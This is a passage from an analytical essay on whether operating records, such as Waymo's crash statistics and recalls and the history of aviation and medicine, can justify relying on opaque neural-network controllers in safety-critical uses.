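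Across three editions of the record, the reduction in serious crashes was 92 per cent after about 170 million miles, 94 per cent after more than 220 million (Waymo, 2026) and 95 per cent after 271 million. All three figures are consistent with the same cumulative total of three serious crashes, so there may have been none in the latest 100 million miles, over which human drivers would have had about 21. But Waymo counts a crash as serious only after a police report confirms it, so late reports could raise the recent count.

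If Waymo replaced its software every six weeks, each release would drive 24 million miles at a rate of 4 million miles a week. Human drivers would have about 90 injury crashes over that distance and Waymo, at its average rate, about 16, so a serious decline in ordinary driving would soon be visible. But even if no one died, 24 million miles would only support an upper limit on the death rate of 12.5 per 100 million miles, which is 11 times the human rate.

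The record also reflects help from remote workers, from whom a car can request information when it meets a confusing situation. Waymo says this has been part of the design from the start, and that an outside audit found its programme consistent with industry best practice. The crash rates therefore describe the combined performance of the cars, the remote workers and the rules about where the cars may drive. They might not apply if the company changed the number of workers, or if many cars needed help at once. In December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped in traffic during widespread power cuts in San Francisco and caused gridlock, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026).

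By May 2026 Waymo operated in 11 US markets, but the comparison with human drivers covers only five areas, none of which gets much snow. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) also pointed out that the cars were restricted to urban roads the company had already mapped. The evidence is stronger in some of the five areas than in others. Waymo reports a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where its cars have driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would be expected to have about two such crashes over that distance, with a 15 per cent chance of having none.

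### Faults that the crash rates barely register

Recalls and investigations in 2025 and 2026 revealed several dangerous faults while the injury figures remained very good. A Waymo recall usually means a software update or a new restriction on where its cars may drive.

In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall because its cars were passing stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had listed 19 cases, including one in which a pupil was still in the road. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that at least five happened after an update meant to fix the problem. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. Most of the violations it was examining happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

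In April 2026 an empty Waymo drove into floodwater in San Antonio and was swept into a creek. WSOC-TV's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that crews recovered it four days later, and that another car had to be rescued from high water in the city on 4 April. The software could detect the water and slow down, but on faster roads it might not stop. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that the recall covered 3,791 vehicles and that regulators estimated all of them had the defect. San Antonio is not among the five areas in the crash comparison.

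Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports that Waymo issued a recall in June after its cars drove into closed freeway construction zones at least 13 times. Eight more cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report on the recall documents. Waymo tightened its restrictions on 6 November, but three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. California then banned Waymo's cars from freeways, and the company stopped using freeways throughout the country.

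The last 11 of these cases caused no collisions or injuries, but they are weak evidence that the fault was harmless. With 11 entries and no collisions, the chance of a collision per entry could still be as high as about 24 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Treating these entries as successes would repeat the mistake NASA made with the shuttle's damaged O-rings. The 11 cases also fall outside the headline comparison, which covers only surface streets.

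The dates show how failures can cluster. If the eight cases in 37 days, about one every five days, had occurred independently, the chance of three or more on a given day would be about 1 in 700. More likely, several cars with the same software met the same roadworks. The 3/t bound treats every mile as a separate trial, but thousands of miles on familiar streets provide little evidence about a new situation that could affect many cars in one day.

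Another recall involved a car that did not retain a police officer's signal. In May 2026 the car stopped correctly for an officer directing traffic at an intersection. Passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer, and when they had gone it drove on without permission and hit another vehicle. Engineers could identify and correct the cause because they knew how the system handled the officer's signal, which they could not have learned from a crash rate.

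Some incidents are harder to judge. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from 17 to under 6 miles per hour before impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. Federal investigators opened inquiries.

### What developers and regulators require besides the record

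Waymo says that it tests new software before release against acceptance criteria for the vehicle, its driving and its operation, and explains in a safety case why no unreasonable risk remains. It does not use its crash record to decide whether the software is safe enough to release, but the record provides a later check on whether this process has worked. The low injury rates are good evidence that it has worked in ordinary city driving. The recalls show that Waymo also approved software with serious gaps, some of which remained after the first attempted repair.

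UL 4600, a standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, also centres on a safety case. Philip Koopman, the critic of bootstrapping on public roads, led the drafting of the standard, which first appeared in 2020. It requires an independent assessment of the safety case but sets no required mileage or crash rate. Developers must also monitor *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether particular claims in the safety case still hold once the cars are in service.

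For example, a developer might claim that its cars fail to stop for at most 1 in 10,000 school buses with flashing lights. If the fleet fails to stop for five of the first 10,000 it meets, the claim is probably false, because a fleet with exactly the claimed failure rate would have five or more failures only about 0.4 per cent of the time. The developer can learn this before a car hits a child. The indicator works only if someone has thought to track school buses and the cars can reliably detect their own violations.

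Government rules differ in how much they require before a car goes into service. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which regulators wrote for conventional cars. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) pointed out that a driverless car could meet every standard and still "drive headfirst into the nearest wall". NHTSA relies largely on crash reports, investigations and recalls after cars are on the road, while states such as California decide whether and where companies may operate.

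United Nations rules, which many countries outside the US apply, require approval before sale. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping on motorway-type roads and combines track and road tests with an audit of the manufacturer's safety analysis. A broader UN draft for automated driving adds a safety case and reporting on vehicles in service. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows self-driving vehicles to be authorised and requires safety principles that aim for them to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

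A careful and competent driver is a stricter benchmark than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Waymo compares its software with a sober, attentive driver in studies of how well it avoids collisions. It says it cannot readily do the same for crash rates, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

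## Arguments over whether an operating record alone can justify reliance

Engineers who understand a machine can still be wrong about it. The people who certified the Boeing 777's heat exchanger knew how it worked but did not foresee that ice could block it, and Boeing's analysts knew how MCAS worked but misjudged how pilots would respond. An operating record can include failures from any cause, even one that nobody thought of. A supporter of neural networks can therefore argue that a long, good record deserves more trust than a good explanation with little experience behind it. Delay could also lead to avoidable deaths. If a network drove twice as safely as people, each year spent waiting for someone to explain it could mean up to 16,000 more deaths in the United States, based on road deaths in 2013.

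### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black‐Box Medical Decisions*, argues against requiring all medical AI to be explainable. He notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century though its mechanism is still uncertain. He thinks trial results in medicine are often more trustworthy than the theories behind the treatments. For example, surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer returning, until trials showed the theory was false. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" because, where knowledge of causes is this incomplete, choosing a simple diagnostic tool over a more accurate but opaque one will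 harm some patients.

He does not extend this view to all engineering. In structural engineering, he says, people understand loads and materials well enough to justify a design by explaining it. He also sets a high standard of evidence for medical systems, which he says developers should test on several data sets and then compare with standard care in a prospective trial. Regulators should limit each system to the tasks it passed, and its accuracy should be reassessed as clinical conditions change.

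Medicine can rely on trials because the effects they are designed to detect are large compared with the risks they might miss. Suppose 10 per cent of patients with a disease die within a year, and a new drug reduces this to 8 per cent. A trial with about 3,200 patients in each group has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the treated patients were simply healthier. If none of the 3,200 treated patients has a fatal reaction to the drug, the true rate of such reactions could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. But the drug prevents 20 deaths per 1,000 patients, so doctors can accept that uncertainty.

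The same kind of trial would be impractical for a safety-critical controller. Suppose a conventional controller has one fatal failure in 10 million hours, and the builders want to show that a network halves this rate. They would need to run each controller for about 470 million hours, and would expect about 47 fatal failures from the conventional controller and 24 from the network. If the network's only benefit is lower fuel consumption, it saves no lives that could offset deaths from a rare fault.

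Drugs are also more stable than networks. Aspirin is the same molecule it was a century ago, and human biology changes slowly, whereas a retrained network is more like a new drug.

Even an accurate medical record can mislead someone who does not know how it arose. London discusses a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk than the general population, because hospitals typically admitted them directly to intensive care. A hospital that used the predictions to decide who could go home would remove the care that kept these patients alive. The Therac-20's interlocks similarly hid its software fault. London proposes using such a system only for the task on which it has been tested, in this case predicting deaths under existing care. This is sensible, but users then need to know what care the patients in the data received.

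*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the medical debate, finds the arguments against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the arguments against all unexplained medical AI. A doctor can ignore a diagnostic tool's advice, but nobody can overrule a network in sole control of a vehicle, so such a network resembles the autonomous systems the review advises against.

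### Licensed drivers and pilots

London points out that human judgement is opaque too. People can explain their decisions afterwards, but their explanations may not match the real causes. We still let them drive after a short test. In Britain, the practical test includes about 40 minutes on the road, which is about 13 miles at 20 miles per hour. By the 3/t bound, 13 miles without a crash would show only that the candidate crashes less than about once every four miles.

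The rest of our confidence comes from experience with other people. Millions of drivers have passed similar tests, and police and insurers have counted their crashes, so we know their crash rate. The examiner only needs to judge whether the candidate belongs with those drivers, and a short test is good enough for that. Suppose 70 per cent of candidates are ready to drive, and the test passes 95 per cent of those who are ready and 20 per cent of those who are not. About 92 per cent of the people who pass are then ready.

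A network that passed the same test would not belong to any group with a known crash rate. If a person drives smoothly through traffic for 40 minutes, we can assume they also recognise a flooded road and know what a police officer's raised hand means. Waymo's recalls show that a driverless car can handle ordinary traffic very well and still make mistakes in situations like these. A builder could try to establish such a group from the records of similar networks, but because of underspecification, membership would be weaker evidence than it is for people.

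Experience with other people is also limited as evidence. The record of ordinary drivers provides little evidence of how well someone can supervise an automated car for eight hours, because supervising is a different task. Airline pilots have to do much more than pass a short test. In the United States they generally need 1,500 hours of flying experience, and they normally work in pairs and take regular checks. Even so, nobody claims that a pilot makes a fatal mistake less than once in a billion hours. The comparison with licensed humans can therefore justify relying on a network that has to match human performance, but not one that has to meet the 10⁻⁹ target.

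Replacing many drivers with one network also changes how the risk is spread. Suppose 1 in 1,000 new drivers has a dangerous weakness. Among 10,000 new drivers, we would expect about ten to have it. If 10,000 cars instead run the same network, and it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a similar weakness, either all of the cars have it or none do. The expected number of dangerous cars is still ten, but there is now a 1 in 1,000 chance that all 10,000 are dangerous.

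However, a shared network builds up a record much faster than a person can. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year for 50 years covers 650,000 miles, far too few to measure their own risk of causing a death. Waymo's fleet, which drives more than 4 million miles a week, covers that distance in little more than a day. For outcomes as common as injury crashes, a fleet's risk can therefore be estimated from its own record instead of other drivers' experience. For deaths, this takes hundreds of millions of miles, preferably driven with the same software.

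### Downer's account of aviation

John Downer, who studies the social side of science and technology at the University of Bristol, disputes that aviation is the clearest case of safety through understanding. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), he argues that tests and models cannot establish the reliability required of the most critical technologies, and that airliners seem to achieve it anyway.

Downer (2017) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that engineers who test a system's parts and combine the results in a model have to judge whether each test resembles real use in every way that matters. To check whether an engine can survive a bird strike, for example, testers fire dead birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones are drier, but experts still dispute how many birds to use, what kind, and how fast to fire them. Birds also fly in flocks, so a strike on one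 engine makes a strike on another more likely.

A few wrong judgements of this kind may not matter if a system only has to run for 10,000 hours between failures. If it has to run for a billion, even a very rare difference between the test and reality can determine whether it meets that target. Downer calls this problem the "march of nines" in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*. Going from 99.99 to 99.999 per cent reliability means allowing for events that happen once in 100,000 hours instead of once in 10,000.

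Yet airliners are extremely safe. Downer cites a 1998 estimate that a traveller who took a random flight every day would need 19,000 years to have a better-than-even chance of dying in a crash, a risk of about 1 in 10 million per flight. He explains this safety by arguing that regulators really judge a new airliner's reliability from how earlier models performed, rather than predicting it from tests. Once satisfied that the changes will do no harm, they expect the new model to be about as reliable.

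This works because manufacturers change the basic design slowly. They put fly-by-wire controls and composite materials in airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades. They also investigate failures and revise their designs. After two Comet airliners crashed in the 1950s, investigators found that cracks that pressure tests had not revealed had formed at the corners of the rectangular windows. Airliners now have rounded windows. The National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) describes designers studying earlier models' accidents, delays and maintenance problems.

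The learning in commercial aviation took decades. Downer notes in a review of Carl Macrae's *Close Calls* that the industry had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, about one per million miles. At that rate, there would be more than 7,000 fatal accidents a year today.

Concorde lacked this history because its wings, materials and cruising speed were all new to passenger aviation. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights before retiring in 2003, with one fatal crash in 2000. If Concorde had been as safe as the average in Downer's estimate, the chance of a fatal crash in that many flights would have been only about 0.5 per cent. Its record before the crash was perfect, but even 50,000 flights without a fatal crash would have supported an upper limit on the fatal crash rate of only about 1 in 17,000 per flight.

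Nuclear reactors have a similar problem, since there were only about 400 in 2011 and their designs varied widely. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts argued that the accidents had little relevance to other plants. Downer replies that if accidents at different reactors do not count as evidence about a plant, those reactors' years without accidents do not count either. By the same reasoning, a driverless-car company that ignores an old release's failures because it has since changed the software should not count that release's safe miles as evidence for the new one.

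Downer's account explains much of aviation's success, but probably gives too little credit to analysis. A military aircraft's record is good evidence about a composite material, but weaker evidence about an airliner's flight-control program, which has different code. The good record of airliner software that Daniels and Tudor describe suggests that careful development also helped. Service experience cannot fully confirm the official targets, because a modern fleet flies only about half the hours needed in its whole life.

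The 737 MAX also shows that a stable design does not guarantee safety. It belonged to a family with decades of service, but MCAS was new. Downer accepts that regulators can never fully define a "light modification". Someone who knows how the aircraft works has to judge which differences matter. Downer's argument therefore supports relying on long records only when they are combined with engineering judgement.

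If builders retrain a network every six weeks, its design is not stable, and they have no reliable way to measure how much it has changed. If they instead froze the network and 10,000 cars each drove eight hours a day, the cars would accumulate about 29 million hours in a year, almost enough to support the road target of 10⁻⁷ per hour. But any known fault in the network would remain for the whole year.

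One way around this is to leave the network unchanged and restrict where it operates. An operator whose cars drive into floodwater could use weather warnings to keep them off roads that might flood. The old record would still apply to the remaining roads, as long as traffic there did not change much. Retraining the network on pictures of floods might solve the problem more completely, but nobody could be sure how well it would recognise a flood that looked different from those in the pictures. The lesson from the Comet is easier to reuse because engineers know why sharp corners concentrate stress.

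### Computational reliabilism

Some philosophers argue that we can be justified in believing the output of a process even if we cannot follow how it works. According to *process reliabilism*, a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. Most people cannot explain how vision works, for example, but they are justified in believing there is a cup on the table when they see one. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) applies this idea to computer simulations and calls it *computational reliabilism*. Durán and Formanek describe many simulations as *epistemically opaque*, by which they mean that a person cannot access and survey every step of the justification for the result, but they argue that we can still trust the results if the process is reliable.

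Later work applies the idea to AI. According to *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), a reliable process gives people "defeasible" reasons to act on its outputs, meaning that new evidence can override those reasons. For example, learning that a driverless car has moved to a city with unfamiliar road markings might override the reasons to rely on it.

People still need a way to find out whether the process is reliable, so computational reliabilists look for *reliability indicators*. In *Beyond transparency* (2025), these lie outside the algorithm and include formal methods, performance measures and the skills of the experts involved. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes three categories: technical robustness, a basis in scientific practice, and acceptance by the communities that use the results.

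Much of this resembles the development evidence that safety engineers already collect, and nobody has shown for either what failure rate a given set of indicators implies. This matters less for a weather model, because forecasters can compare its predictions with the weather every day. But two controllers with failure rates of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁸ per hour could have been built by the same respected team with the same methods, and 10,000 hours of testing would rarely distinguish them.

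Safety can also require far more reliability than an ordinary belief does. If a car fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, the belief that it will get through the next hour safely is correct 99.999 per cent of the time, and most people would call it justified. Yet a fleet of 10,000 such cars, each driving eight hours a day, would have about 24 dangerous failures a month.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys argues that a face-recognition system might identify criminal suspects correctly almost every time, but a single disastrous mistake might still make us stop calling it reliable. Safety engineers avoid part of this problem by counting dangerous failures separately and setting stricter limits for those that do more harm. But the worst failures are usually the rarest, so their rates are hard to measure.

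A regulator cannot base a decision on a controller's reliability unless someone has established it. A reliabilist could reply that trusting a reliable controller is justified even if nobody can prove its reliability, and that may be right as a theory of knowledge. But *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that people responsible for computer systems cannot simply assume the results are correct when an error could have serious moral or legal consequences. Computational reliabilism gives a good reason not to reject a network merely because it is opaque, but the regulator still needs evidence of its failure rate.

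### Where a record suffices

A record is most useful when the reliability requirement is modest, the system and its surroundings stay the same, and people can contain the harm from a failure. For example, a town might tolerate one minor bump per 1,000 hours from small delivery robots that travel along pavements at walking pace. Ten robots running continuously can collect the necessary 3,000 hours in under two weeks, and nobody needs to explain how the neural network inside them works. If the robots start bumping into people on a new kind of pavement, the operator will find out after a few bruises and can stop them.

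Containment matters because people may be wrong about whether conditions have stayed the same. With the delivery robot, they can discover their mistake with little harm. Bloomfield and Rushby consider testing alone insufficient for anything beyond "everyday risks". They accept some learning by doing with new technologies where some failures are tolerable, but not where a failure would be irreversible or do very serious harm to society.

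The table applies these considerations to several possible uses of a neural network. The figures for the robot, the eye scans and the network with a backup are illustrative.

| Use | Failure rate to support | Stability | Containment | Does a record suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement delivery robot | One bump per 1,000 hours | Occasional retraining | Minor injuries, easy to stop | Yes, with a new test after each change |
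| Screening eye scans | A few missed cases per 100 | Fixed network, similar patients | Later check-ups catch many misses | Yes, after a good trial |
| Driverless taxi: injuries | No worse than human drivers | Frequent updates, familiar cities | Limited, but a rise soon shows | Yes, if the operator checks each release |
| Driverless taxi: deaths | 10⁻⁷ per hour | Frequent updates | Poor, since all cars share faults | Only after about 30 million hours with one version |
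| Network with a proven, independent backup | One unsafe command per 1,000 hours | Retraining possible | Backup prevents harm | Yes for the network, no for the backup |
| Sole control of an airliner | 10⁻⁹ per hour | Even a fixed network is too new | None | No |

In the rows marked "yes", someone still has to know that the conditions are similar and that the record includes every relevant failure. A record can therefore replace an explanation of the network's inner workings, but it can't replace all knowledge of how people use the network.

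Deaths caused by driverless taxis are the hardest case, because the fleet has to carry passengers while it collects the operating hours needed as evidence. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that society could set a less strict target for some systems early in their service. They want people to debate this openly as a decision about acceptable risk, so that nobody has to claim more than the technical evidence supports.

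If people accept that uncertainty, they also need to plan for the estimate being wrong. Downer makes this argument about nuclear power. A US study in 1957 examined the consequences of a major reactor accident. After a 1975 study concluded that such accidents were extremely unlikely, regulators gave them less attention, and evacuation plans concentrated on small leaks. For driverless taxis, a plan for major failures would cover a fault that affects thousands of cars at once, and would specify who can stop the fleet and where the cars should go.
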